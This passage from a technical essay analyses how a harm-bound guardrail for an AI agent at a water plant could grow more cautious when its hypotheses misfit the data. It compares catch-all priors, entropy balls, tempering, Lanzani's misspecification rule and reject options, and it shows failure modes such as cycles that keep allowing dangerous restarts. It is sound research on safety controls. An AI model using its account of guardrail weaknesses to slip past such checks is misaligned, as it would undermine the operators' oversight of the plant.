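The limit depends on two conditions. First, the p-value must be uniform when the hypotheses are adequate, so the guardrail needs a calibrated p-value. A raw posterior predictive p-value would usually give the catch-all too little weight. Second, $-\ln p$ must have a decreasing failure rate when the hypotheses are inadequate. Roughly, this means that among p-values below some cut-off, the share below half the cut-off grows as the cut-off shrinks.

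That condition can fail. In a later report, *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, Sellke (2017) examined t tests, which compare an average with a spread estimated from the same data. With only four observations (three degrees of freedom), the Bayes factor at $p = 0.001$ can be more than 2.5 times the formula's limit, so the catch-all's weight could exceed 0.57. In the more regular cases he examined, three quarters of the limit was a reasonable estimate of the Bayes factor, which would put the weight near 0.29.

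A long log causes a different problem, because even a trivial error in the four hypotheses could push the catch-all's weight towards 1. Sellke and colleagues say that an exact hypothesis normally approximates a small interval around it, and that this approximation fails when the sample is very large. Any model of a water plant almost certainly contains some error, so a prior of 1% on the catch-all only makes sense if the catch-all means that the hypotheses are wrong enough to matter.

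### Choosing the assumed harm

At $p = 0.001$, the guardrail refuses the restart if $h_0$ is 1, which gives a bound of 0.36, but allows it if $h_0$ is 0.02, which gives 0.0135. The evidence of misfit is the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from $h_0$. That evidence can help set $e$ but not $h_0$.

Neither of those values makes a sensible rule. An $h_0$ at or below the harm threshold can never cause a refusal, because the bound is then an average of two numbers that are both at most 0.02. Even at $p = 0.000001$, where the catch-all's weight may reach 0.996, the bound with $h_0 = 0.02$ stays just under the threshold. With $h_0 = 1$, the 1% prior alone raises the bound to 0.0199. Any p-value below about 0.32 then raises it above the threshold, and an adequate set of hypotheses produces such a p-value almost a third of the time.

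An intermediate value needs a source. The burst rate over all past restarts is easy to obtain, but most of those restarts happened while the plant was behaving normally. The rate among restarts that followed a misfit would be more relevant, but a plant will have few of them, and the next misfit may have a different cause. Engineers could estimate the value themselves, which would at least make the judgment explicit. Whatever the source, $h_0$ should vary with the action, since opening a drain valve slightly and restarting a pump aren't equally dangerous in a plant that nobody understands. The fallback needs an $h_0$ too, because such a plant may also be dangerous with the pump off.

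The break-even $h_0$ also depends on the prior weight. If the prior weight were 0.1%, the catch-all's weight at $p = 0.001$ would be at most 0.05, and the break-even $h_0$ would rise from 0.039 to 0.21.

Designers might prefer to treat the catch-all as a fifth hypothesis in the cautious set, which fits the logic of taking a maximum better than averaging does. However, this can lower the bound as the fit gets worse. A catch-all weight of 0.35 shrinks the weight of Hypothesis 4 from 0.05 to 0.0325, below the 0.04 it needs to stay in the set. The bound then becomes the larger of $h_0$ and 0.004. If $h_0$ is 0.005, the bound falls from 0.010 to 0.005. The averaged formula avoids this as long as $h_0$ is at least 0.010.

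### The worst case within an entropy ball

Instead of adding a hypothesis, designers can stop taking the existing ones at their word. If a hypothesis gives a harm probability $h$, the guardrail considers every alternative probability $h'$ within a relative entropy of $r$ nats, and uses the highest:

$$h'\ln\frac{h'}{h} + (1-h')\ln\frac{1-h'}{1-h} \;\le\; r$$

The set of distributions that satisfy such a limit is a *relative-entropy ball* of radius $r$. Watson and Holmes trace the idea through several fields, starting with Abraham Wald's minimax rule of 1950, which guarded against the worst possible state of the world, however implausible. They consider that rule too pessimistic to be practical. Control engineers later studied disturbances that work against the operator within fixed limits. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent then used entropy balls to study policy under macroeconomic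 models that might be wrong.

For the restart, $h$ is 0.010, and the bound grows quickly with the radius.

| Radius $r$, in nats | 0 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised bound | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.36 | 1 |

A radius of 0.004 nats is enough to reach the threshold because a small relative entropy allows a large proportional change in the probability of a rare event. According to *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), the worst case over a small entropy ball is approximately a weighted sum of a mean and a standard deviation. For an event with probability 0.010, the standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the mean, so adding even a small multiple of it raises the worst case considerably. At a radius of 0.05, the guardrail would refuse any action with an original harm bound above about 0.0006.

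Unlike the catch-all, the ball requires no assumed harm, but the designers have to set $r$. They could set it equal to the misfit signal, since both are in nats, but the bound would then depend on whether they use the average or the total excess loss and, for the average, on the length of the log. In the one-in-a-million case the log had 13.8 nats of excess loss. If the log has 1,000 entries, the average excess $m$ is 0.0138. Using that as the radius gives a bound of 0.031, and the rule refuses the restart. If the log has 10,000 entries, $m$ is 0.00138, the bound is 0.016, and the rule allows it. If the designers use the total instead of the average, the bound is 1 whatever the length of the log.

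The deeper problem is that $m$ and $r$ concern different errors. The relative entropy between reality and a hypothesis, taken over the log and the harm together, is the error in predicting the log plus the average error in predicting the harm once the log is known. The misfit signal $m$ estimates the first error, while $r$ limits the second. As the control room's heating schedule showed, one can be large while the other is zero. Setting $r$ from $m$ therefore assumes that the two errors rise together, and the designers would have to justify this assumption with past cases.

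The ball also cannot raise the bound above zero for an action that every hypothesis gives a harm probability of exactly zero. This holds at any radius, because relative entropy is infinite whenever an alternative allows something that the hypothesis rules out.

### Balls around the posterior

It matters what the ball surrounds. Watson and Holmes put theirs around the posterior. They prove that the worst distribution in such a ball has a simple form, in which each hypothesis's weight is multiplied by an exponential of its loss:

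$$\text{new weight of hypothesis } i \;\propto\; P(i \mid D)\,\exp(\lambda\,L_i)$$

$L_i$ is the loss under hypothesis $i$, here its harm probability, and $\lambda$ grows with the radius. This is easy to compute from a sampler's draws because it only requires reweighting them. But the reweighted average can't exceed the highest harm probability among the draws, so for the restart it stays at or below 0.010 at any radius. A radius of 0.05 raises it from 0.0022 to 0.0029, whereas the same radius around Hypothesis 4's own prediction gave 0.055.

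Robert and Rousseau (2016) raise a more worrying objection in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a comment on Watson and Holmes's work. With a lot of data the posterior concentrates, and a ball of fixed radius around it then contains very little variety. The decision looks robust even though the model may be badly wrong. If Hypothesis 1 had a weight of 0.9999 and Hypothesis 4 the rest, a radius of 0.05 would raise the average harm only from 0.0010 to 0.0011. The correction would shrink as more of the log arrived, whether or not the hypotheses fitted.

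Robert and Rousseau also doubt that anyone can choose the radius well, because entropy balls are too abstract for intuition to help. They suggest setting limits directly on some quantity of interest, or allowing only posteriors that can predict the actual data, though they admit the second idea is vague. In the one-in-a-million case, the second idea would rule out every posterior, because no reweighting of the four hypotheses predicts the strange entry any better.

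### The penalty form

Instead of a hard limit on $h'$, the guardrail can charge for distance. It maximizes $h'$ minus $1/\lambda$ times the relative entropy, which gives

$$B_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 - h + h\exp(\lambda)\right)$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty on distance becomes so large that the bound returns to $h$. For the restart, the bound is 0.017 at $\lambda = 1$, reaches the threshold of 0.020 at $\lambda = 1.28$, and rises to 0.18 at $\lambda = 5$ and 0.54 at $\lambda = 10$.

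Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a general version from axioms about rational choice. Their decision maker has a set of models with some scientific motivation and fears that none of them is correct. The decision maker therefore also considers distributions outside the set, which they call a "protective belt", and discounts each one by its distance from the nearest model. With relative entropy as the distance, this is the same as computing the penalized worst case for each model separately and then taking the worst result. (Their $\lambda$ multiplies the entropy, so it is the inverse of the one here.)

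To apply this to the harm bound, the guardrail would compute $B_\lambda$ for each hypothesis in the cautious set and take the highest. A distinction in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), a thesis that builds on this theory, helps explain why both steps are necessary. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, assuming one of them is, and *misspecification* is the possibility that none is. The maximum over the cautious set deals with ambiguity, and the penalty deals with misspecification. The ordinary harm bound is the special case in which the decision maker does not worry about misspecification at all.

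The penalized figure, though, is a harm probability minus a penalty, so it should not be compared with $C$ as if it were a probability itself. At $\lambda = 1.28$, the maximizing $h'$ is 0.035, at a distance of 0.019 nats, and the formula subtracts a penalty of 0.015 to give 0.020. An entropy ball with a radius of 0.019 would give 0.035, and the rule would refuse the action. Designers who want $C$ to remain a limit on the probability of harm should use the ball. The penalty form is more convenient when $\lambda$ has to change over time, as in Giacomo Lanzani's rule, which ties $\lambda$ to how badly the models have fitted so far.

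### Bayesian ambiguity sets

Recent work in operations research combines the posterior with a worst case in several ways. An *ambiguity set*, such as an entropy ball, is the set of distributions over which a decision maker takes the worst case. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimisation with Bayesian Ambiguity Sets*, built such sets from the posterior. They tested them on the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order stock before knowing the demand, and found that decisions based on these sets performed better on new data than those from an earlier method that averages the worst cases.

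Applied to the restart, with all four hypotheses and their original weights, the variants give quite different bounds:

| How the rule combines the hypotheses | Bound at $r = 0.004$ | Bound at $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case over the four balls | 0.020 | 0.055 |
| Average of the four worst cases, by posterior weight | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Worst case in one ball around the average prediction | 0.008 | 0.030 |
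| Worst case among distributions whose average distance from the four is at most $r$ | 0.006 | 0.027 |

At the smaller radius, the three rules that average allow the restart and give values below the original harm bound of 0.010. Averaging reduces the influence of Hypothesis 4, which has only 5% of the weight, whereas the cautious set is meant to let a plausible hypothesis block an action even when it has little weight. A guardrail that used one of these rules would need a larger radius to compensate.

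Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) explain in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* that a larger radius has its own drawbacks. When the model is wrong, the set must be large enough to contain the true distribution, and it then also includes unlikely and very pessimistic distributions. The paper illustrates this with a bell-curve model fitted to data in which 20% of the observations are outliers, which pull the posterior towards them. The average relative entropy from the fitted models is then 0.42 for the true distribution but only 0.17 for a misleading one with a higher mean. Any radius large enough to include the true distribution therefore also includes the misleading one, and the decision maker has to guard against it.

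Dellaporta and colleagues replace both the posterior and the distance. Their method repeatedly draws a plausible version of the data's distribution, without assuming that the model is right, and finds the model closest to each draw. It then averages those models' predictions and puts a ball around the average, using the maximum mean discrepancy instead of relative entropy. In the example, the true distribution now lies closer than the misleading one, at 0.55 against 0.65. This distance also removes the blind spot about events that every model rules out. They report better results on new data than other methods in newsvendor and investment problems with several kinds of misspecification.

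I would hesitate to use this method in a guardrail without changes. In the bell-curve example, the outliers are contamination, and a good decision ignores them. At the water plant, the strange pressure pattern may be the first sign of the mechanism that bursts a main, and a method that discounts it would discard the most important evidence. The method is better suited to faulty readings, such as those from a sticking gauge, than to a missing hypothesis. Its theory also assumes independent observations, which an agent rarely has.

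### Tempering the likelihood

The last method leaves the harm predictions alone and changes the weights. *Tempering* raises each likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes's rule:

$$P_\eta(i \mid D) \propto P(i)\,P(D \mid i)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and with $\eta = 0$ the data have no influence. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen developed SafeBayes to choose $\eta$ when the model may be wrong. It tries several values and keeps the one for which hypotheses drawn from the tempered posterior best predict each observation from the ones before it.

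At $\eta = 0.5$, the weights of the plant's four hypotheses flatten from 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. The average harm rises from 0.0022 to 0.0030. The harm bound stays at 0.010, even at $\eta = 0$, because Hypothesis 4 was already in the cautious set and no hypothesis predicts greater harm. Tempering can restore a hypothesis that the data had excluded from the cautious set, so with $\alpha = 0.06$ it would raise the bound from 0.004 to 0.010. But tempering cannot raise the bound above the highest harm predicted by any hypothesis the sampler has found.

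The one-in-a-million entry doesn't affect SafeBayes's choice of $\eta$ either. It adds the same loss for every value of $\eta$, so it cancels, just as the common factor does in the posterior.

Tempering is more useful against false confidence. In the fair-coin example, an excess of ten heads gave odds of about 4,800 to 1 for a false hypothesis. At $\eta = 0.1$ the same excess gives odds of 2.3 to 1, and both hypotheses stay in the cautious set. If they disagree about the harm from an action, the bound no longer drops when the wrong one happens to have more weight. Tempering also preserves the original guarantee if one hypothesis is true and the designers fix $\eta$ in advance, because the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight still does not rise on average.

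### What each method does to a safer action

The methods also differ in how well they distinguish dangerous actions from mild ones. Suppose the agent could open a drain valve instead of restarting the pump, and the harm is 0.0001 under all four hypotheses. The misfit is the same as before, so the catch-all weight is still 0.35, or the radius is still 0.05.

| Method | What the designers must choose | Bound for the restart | Bound for the valve |
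|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Catch-all, with $h_0 = 0.1$ for both actions | Prior weight and $h_0$ | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| Entropy ball around each hypothesis | Radius | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Tempering | Exponent, or a rule for it | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

The catch-all blocks both actions and gives them nearly the same bound, because most of each bound comes from the shared $h_0$. The entropy ball blocks the restart and allows the valve, which is the better decision if the hypotheses are roughly right about which actions are mild. But that ranking comes from four hypotheses that have just failed to predict the plant. If they are missing a blocked drain, the valve could be the more dangerous choice, and the ball would still allow it at a radius of 0.05. A separate $h_0$ for each action could correct the ranking, but only if whoever set the values knew about the drain.

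## How quickly caution should grow with unexplained evidence

In the penalty form of the harm bound, the guardrail allows the restart when $\lambda$ is below 1.28 and blocks it when $\lambda$ is above 1.28. Designers who fix $\lambda$ in advance therefore decide whether to allow the restart before the plant has produced any evidence about how well the hypotheses fit. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) instead makes $\lambda$ depend on the evidence and works out how fast it should rise when no hypothesis explains the observations. His examples are taxpayers and central banks, and his theorems concern long-run payoffs, so only part of the theory applies to preventing harm.

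### Measuring fit against a wider set

Lanzani's decision maker repeatedly picks an action, observes an outcome and receives a payoff. It has a set $Q$ of hypotheses and updates their weights by Bayes's rule. To evaluate an action, it computes the penalized worst case under each hypothesis and averages the results by posterior weight. To set $\lambda$, it compares $Q$ with a wider set $N$, which contains all of $Q$ and many other distributions:

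$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \ln\frac{\max_{p \in N}\,p(x_1,\dots,x_t)}{\max_{q \in Q}\,q(x_1,\dots,x_t)} \qquad\qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\mathrm{LLR}_t}{c\,t}$$

The *log-likelihood ratio* (LLR) is how much better, in nats, the best distribution in $N$ fits the first $t$ observations than the best hypothesis in $Q$ does. The constant $c$ is positive, and a smaller $c$ makes the decision maker more cautious. The extra distributions in $N$ only measure the fit, so they don't need to describe how the plant works or predict what a restart would do.

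If there are finitely many possible outcomes, $N$ can contain every distribution over them, and the best alternative is then the one that matches the observed frequencies. The LLR therefore detects the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, which the misfit signal $m$ missed. The LLR grows by the full relative entropy of 0.368 nats per toss.

For continuous measurements such as pressure, $N$ can't contain every distribution. A distribution that puts all its probability on exactly the readings that occurred would fit infinitely better than any smooth one, so the LLR would be infinite however good the hypotheses were. Lanzani therefore limits $N$ to suitably smooth distributions and assumes the true one is among them.

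### Accumulated and average misfit

The rule divides the LLR by $t$, so $\lambda$ depends on the average misfit per observation. The average behaves very differently from the accumulated misfit, which is the LLR itself.

Suppose first that the plant's hypotheses fit perfectly except for one strange pressure pattern, to which they gave a probability of one in a million per entry. In a log of 1,000 entries, the best fixed alternative gives the pattern a probability of one in a thousand, so the LLR is about 5.9 nats. This is less than the 13.8 nats of excess loss because no fixed distribution could have predicted *which* entry would be strange. Now suppose instead that the best hypothesis is slightly wrong on every entry, losing 0.01 nats each time.

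| Entries in the log | One strange entry: accumulated | One strange entry: average | Steady error: accumulated | Steady error: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.0059 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 0.00036 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.000014 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

If the pattern never recurs, even the accumulated misfit shrinks, since the hypotheses predicted one occurrence in a million entries. If the error is steady, the accumulated misfit grows without limit although the hypotheses are no worse than before, much as the p-value of a sensitive check falls towards zero as data accumulate. Caution based on accumulated misfit will therefore eventually become extreme, however small the steady error is.

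The average, however, reacts slowly to change. If the hypotheses fit perfectly for 100,000 entries and then start losing 1 nat per entry, the average needs more than 5,000 more entries to reach 0.05. Lanzani avoids this problem by assuming that each action always has the same distribution of outcomes. In an earlier version of the paper, Lanzani (2024) notes that this assumption keeps the true extent of misspecification constant over time, and that much of the work following Hansen and Sargent does not make it. A real plant ages, so a guardrail would probably need to average over a recent window, which Lanzani's theorems don't cover.

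### What the proportional rule guarantees

Lanzani's first theorem shows that two properties together favour the average. The first is *safety*. A rule is safe if, however wrong the hypotheses are, its long-run average payoff is at most a small $\varepsilon$ below the best payoff that the decision maker can guarantee whatever the outcome. The second is that caution should barely reduce the payoff when some hypothesis is very close to the truth.

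One of Lanzani's proofs uses a betting game to show why the two properties conflict. On each coin toss, the decision maker can bet one unit on heads, bet one unit on tails, or stay out and get zero. It sees every toss, even when it stays out. Its two hypotheses are that heads has probability 0.9 and that heads has probability 0.4.

Suppose the true probability is 0.6. The hypothesis of 0.4 is closer in relative entropy, at 0.081 nats per toss against 0.311, so the posterior concentrates on it. An ordinary Bayesian then bets on tails forever and loses an average of 0.2 per toss, while not betting would lose nothing. A cautious decision maker who believes the 0.4 hypothesis prefers not betting to betting on tails once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.405. Under the proportional rule, $\lambda$ settles at $0.081/c$, so the decision maker stops betting if $c$ is below 0.2.

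Now suppose the true probability is 0.94. The hypothesis of 0.9 is nearly right, with a misfit of only 0.010 nats per toss, and betting on heads wins 0.88 on average. A rule that reacts too strongly to small errors would give this up. Here are the long-run results for three rules:

| Rule for $\lambda$ | Heads has probability 0.6 | Heads has probability 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| LLR divided by $t^{1.5}$ | Bets on tails, loses 0.20 per toss | Bets on heads, wins 0.88 per toss |
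| LLR divided by $0.1\,t$ | Stays out | Bets on heads, wins 0.88 per toss |
| LLR divided by $\sqrt{t}$ | Stays out | Stays out for good after about 46,000 tosses |

Lanzani proves that for any decision problem and any $\varepsilon$, some $c$ gives the proportional rule both properties. He also proves that in some decision problems, including this one, no rule whose $\lambda$ grows faster or slower than the average LLR has both. In an earlier, slightly different version of the result, Lanzani adds that Hansen and Sargent's original method, which uses a single model and a fixed $\lambda$, doesn't have both properties either.

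The proof that the proportional rule is safe starts from a case where the decision maker takes an action in a noticeable share of periods even though it does worse than the guaranteed payoff. If the hypotheses explain the action's results well, the decision maker knows the action is bad and drops it. If they don't, the average misfit stays above some positive level. With a small enough $c$, $\lambda$ is then so high that the decision maker rejects any action that could turn out worse than the guarantee.

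The value of $c$ in the theorem depends on the decision problem and on $\varepsilon$, so there is no universal constant. In the betting game, any value between about 0.005 and 0.2 works for both coins. The theorem's guarantee about nearly correct hypotheses also excludes losses from what economists call *self-confirming* behaviour, in which the decision maker correctly predicts the results of its own action but is wrong about actions it never takes. For example, the operators who always lower the pressure before a restart could be needlessly careful forever, and the rule would still satisfy the theorem.

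### Where each rule ends up

Lanzani's second theorem describes what happens if the decision maker eventually settles on one action and no hypothesis exactly matches its results.

If $\lambda$ grows more slowly than the average misfit, it goes to zero, and the decision maker ends up completely trusting the best-fitting wrong hypothesis. The action is then a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a concept from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014). It is the best action for someone who believes the closest hypothesis, where the action itself affects which hypothesis looks closest. Formenti points out that only an outside analyst, not the players, considers the possibility that every hypothesis is wrong in such an equilibrium.

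If $\lambda$ grows faster than the average misfit, as it does when set to the LLR divided by $\sqrt{t}$, then $\lambda$ goes to infinity. The decision maker then judges each action by the worst outcome that its hypotheses don't completely exclude, and a guardrail would eventually block almost everything. With the steady error of 0.01 nats per entry, $\lambda$ would equal $0.01\sqrt{t}$, so the guardrail would block the restart after about 16,000 entries. After about 540,000 entries, it would also block opening the drain valve, even though the hypotheses give that action only a 0.0001 probability of causing harm.

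Under the proportional rule, $\lambda$ settles at the misfit of the best hypothesis divided by $c$. The decision maker still acts on its best hypotheses, but with a lasting discount for how badly they fit.

Lanzani illustrates the difference with a person who can earn an income of 1 or 2. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2, and earning 2 takes extra effort worth 0.4. After tax and effort, earning 1 leaves 0.75 and earning 2 leaves 0.6, so the person should earn 1. But they wrongly believe that one rate applies to every income. While earning 2, they see a rate of 50% and conclude that earning 1 would leave only 0.5, so they keep working too much, which is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

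The tax rate also varies at random, with a variance of 1, while the person assumes a variance of 2. Even the best single rate therefore misfits the bills, by

$$\ln\sqrt{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.097 \text{ nats}$$

Because the assumed errors follow a bell curve, the penalized worst case is the expected payoff minus $\lambda/2$ times the payoff's variance. The variance is 2 for the lower income and 8 for the higher. While earning 2, the person values the lower income at $0.5 - \lambda$ and the higher at $0.6 - 4\lambda$. The person prefers the lower income when $\lambda$ exceeds 1/30, which happens when $c$ is below about 2.9.

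Lanzani's figures for this example contain a mistake. He sets $c$ to 10, reports values of −0.5 for low effort and −1.4 for high effort, and concludes that the person would stop earning the higher income. But at $c = 10$, $\lambda$ is only about 0.01 and the values are 0.49 and 0.56, so the person would keep earning the higher income. The mistake doesn't affect the general result that the proportional rule never makes the overwork worse in problems of this type. Lanzani connects this result to a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky, who found that about 40% of people held beliefs matching the single-rate simplification but that 20% fewer acted on it. He acknowledges that the data would also fit a population in which everyone holds the mistaken belief but responds to it weakly.

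More caution doesn't always help, because it favors the action with the most predictable payoff, which may not be the best one. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer fails to realize that sellers who ask for more tend to have better goods, and so bids too low. Because the buyer's misfit is positive, the buyer becomes more cautious, which makes a bid of zero more attractive. If the original mistake had already stopped all trade, the caution keeps it from resuming.

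### Cycles of caution

The decision maker may never settle on one action. Lanzani's main example is a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy. Its model describes the conservative policy perfectly but leaves out the extra variability in inflation that the aggressive one causes. While the bank is conservative, the model explains the data well, so the average misfit falls, and $\lambda$ falls with it. At a low $\lambda$ the aggressive policy looks better because it reduces unemployment. The bank adopts it, inflation varies more than the model predicts, $\lambda$ rises, and the bank becomes conservative again. Lanzani shows that neither policy can last if $c$ is small enough, and he relates this to the cycles in monetary policy that Thomas Sargent documented.

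He proves in his third theorem that if the share of time spent on each action converges, the limiting shares are consistent with the $\lambda$ they produce. When the decision maker alternates between two actions, $\lambda$ must make it indifferent between them.

This is a serious problem for a guardrail. Suppose the agent proposes a restart at every decision, the true probability of a burst is 0.2, and the closest hypothesis still puts it at 0.010. Each restart then adds an average of 0.43 nats of misfit. Suppose also that the hypotheses perfectly explain what happens when the pump stays off. If restarts make up a share $s$ of all decisions, $\lambda$ is $0.43\,s/c$. The guardrail allows another restart whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.28, so the share settles at about $3c$.

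| $c$ | Restarts per 1,000 decisions | Bursts per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 149 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 0.6 |

A smaller $c$ makes restarts rarer but never ends them, because each uneventful period with the pump off dilutes the evidence against restarting. The guardrail therefore only makes a dangerous action less frequent, when it should prevent it.

### Switching models at a threshold

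A decision maker could replace its model when it finds a better one, instead of becoming gradually more cautious. Ba (2021) studies such an agent in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*. The agent has a current model and one competitor, each with its own adjustable parameters. It tracks the Bayes factor in favour of the competitor and switches when this exceeds a fixed threshold. Between switches, it trusts the current model completely.

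The Bayes factor accumulates, so a high threshold delays a switch but doesn't prevent it. If the competitor gains an average of 0.01 nats per entry, it passes a threshold of 100 after about 460 entries and a threshold of 10,000 after about 920. Ba shows that a less accurate model eventually loses to a more accurate one at any threshold.

A wrong model can still survive forever, even against the true one, when it leads the agent to actions whose results it predicts perfectly, so that the true model never gains an advantage. The wrong model must also start with a prior weight of more than one divided by the threshold on the parameters that make those predictions, or unlucky early data may trigger a switch. At a threshold of 20, that weight is more than 5%. Lowering the threshold makes it easier to abandon a wrong model, but also easier to abandon a correct one after a run of misleading data.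 In one of Ba's applications, a simplistic two-sided view of politics replaces the correct view and then persists.

The more important limitation for a guardrail is that the Bayes factor measures only relative fit. Ba notes that the agent may not switch if an observation is very improbable under both models. The strange pressure pattern would not change any Bayes factor between the four hypotheses, just as it left their posterior weights unchanged. The LLR would change, since $N$ contains distributions that give the pattern a higher probability. Ba contrasts this kind of switching with Pietro Ortoleva's rule, in which the agent changes its prior whenever something happens that it considered sufficiently improbable. Ortoleva's rule responds to absolute misfit, but after switching, the agent again acts as if its new beliefs were right.

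### From average payoffs to preventing harm

To apply Lanzani's rule to harm, let the payoff be −1 if an action causes harm and 0 otherwise. His penalized worst case for each hypothesis is then the negative of the harm bound $B_\lambda$. The safety property then means that the long-run frequency of harm is at most $\varepsilon$, provided that refusing is certain to be harmless.

That proviso matters because if leaving the pump off could also cause harm, no action has a guaranteed payoff above −1. Every rule is then safe in Lanzani's sense, including one that never refuses an action.

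Even with a harmless fallback, a limit on the long-run average gives little protection against irreversible events. A single disaster doesn't change the average over an unlimited run, and neither do infinitely many if they become rare enough. The rule also does nothing to prevent the first disaster, because $\lambda$ is zero before there is any unexplained evidence, so the guardrail allows the restart based on untested hypotheses. Lanzani's model leaves out irreversibility. It assumes that each action has the same distribution of outcomes in every period, whatever happened before, but in a real plant a burst main changes what every later action does.

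Lanzani's decision maker is also myopic, meaning it considers only the current period's payoff. It would approve an action that is harmless today but uses up the reserve water needed for an emergency tomorrow. He discusses extending the theory to forward-looking decision makers, but under the most direct extension, they form plans they later refuse to carry out.

Another limitation is that Lanzani assumes $N$ contains the true distribution. This is easier to satisfy than realizability, because the distributions in $N$ need no interpretation and $N$ can include every distribution when there are finitely many outcomes. The assumption is more restrictive with continuous measurements, and Lanzani admits that it is especially undesirable for his first theorem. He reports that the working paper proves the theorem under a suitably relaxed version of the assumption. He also averages over hypotheses,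 whereas the guardrail takes the highest harm bound in the cautious set, so his theorems don't directly apply to a guardrail that combines that maximum with his rule for $\lambda$.

The case for tying caution to the average misfit instead of the total seems to hold despite these objections. Lanzani's reason for using a single $\lambda$ for all hypotheses also applies here. The posterior weights already penalize poor fit, so giving each hypothesis its own $\lambda$ based on its fit would count the same evidence twice. If the rule takes a maximum, this would also be perverse, because the worst-fitting hypothesis in the cautious set would get the largest increase in its harm bound.

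Designers should change two other parts of the rule. They could add a fixed number of nats to the LLR before dividing by $ct$, so that $\lambda$ starts high and falls only as evidence of a good fit accumulates. With $c = 0.01$, adding 12.8 nats would block the restart for the first 1,000 entries even if the fit were perfect. The addition's effect on the average shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, so it wouldn't affect Lanzani's long-run results.

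They could also compute the average misfit separately for each kind of action. In the cycles example, restarts would then have an average misfit of about 0.43 nats however long the pump stayed off, and at $c = 0.01$ their $\lambda$ would be about 43. The guardrail would stop restarts after the first few bursts instead of allowing 30 in every 1,000 decisions. But $\lambda$ for restarts could then never fall on its own, because refused restarts add nothing to the log.

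## Refusing outright above a misfit threshold

The rules so far turn misfit into a higher harm figure, then compare that figure with the harm threshold. A guardrail could instead use a *hard veto*, which refuses every action while the misfit signal is past a misfit threshold, whatever the harm bound. At the water plant, it could refuse every action while the calibrated p-value is below 0.01. A veto needs no assumed harm, radius or $\lambda$. Most of the theory of refusal concerns classifiers that may decline to label an input, and it suggests that a separate veto is usually not the best way to use a misfit signal.

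### Chow's rule

The basic rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s and published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. A classifier refuses to answer if the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to refusing. If an error has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of 0.02, the classifier answers only when it assigns its best answer a probability of at least 98%.

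The guardrail's ordinary rule has the same form as Chow's, except that it uses the highest harm probability in the cautious set where Chow would use the average. If a burst main counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from a restart is its probability of harm, and the harm threshold $C = 0.02$ is the loss from refusing, so fifty refusals are as bad as one burst.

Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are right, but here those probabilities come from the hypotheses in doubt. The one-in-a-million pressure pattern did not change the average or highest harm, so both versions of the rule still allow the restart.

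*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing happens with classifiers. Suppose a classifier has learned four kinds of pump fault but has never seen a fifth. In one pump, each known fault has a probability of 0.25. In another, each has a probability of 0.05 and the unknown fault has 0.8. The classifier divides all the probability among the faults it knows, so it gives each of them 0.25 in both pumps, and no confidence threshold can separate the two cases. If a single known fault had all of the remaining 0.2 in the second pump, the classifier would give that fault a probability of 1, although it would be wrong 80% of the time.

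### Adding misfit to the risk

An input is *out-of-distribution*, or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different source from the training data. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. At the plant, the input would be the log, and it would be unfamiliar if none of the four hypotheses described it.

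Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let $p_I(x)$ and $p_O(x)$ be the probabilities that the familiar and unfamiliar sources produce input $x$. Answering costs $r(x)$ on average if the input is familiar and $h_0$ if it is not. Refusing costs $C$ in both cases, although the paper allows two different costs. Weighting each cost by how often it arises, refusing is better when

$$(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\,h_0 \;>\; C\left[(1-\pi)\,p_I(x) + \pi\,p_O(x)\right]$$

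Dividing by $(1-\pi)\,p_I(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x) + (h_0 - C)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} \;>\; C$$

The left-hand side is the estimated risk plus a multiple of the likelihood ratio $p_O(x)/p_I(x)$, which acts as the misfit score. If there are no unfamiliar inputs, $\pi$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

Multiplying the likelihood ratio by $\pi/(1-\pi)$ gives the odds that this input is unfamiliar. If $e$ is the corresponding probability, the condition becomes $e\,h_0 + (1-e)\,r(x) > C$, which is the earlier catch-all calculation. That formula is therefore the optimal rule for these losses if $e$ and $h_0$ are right.

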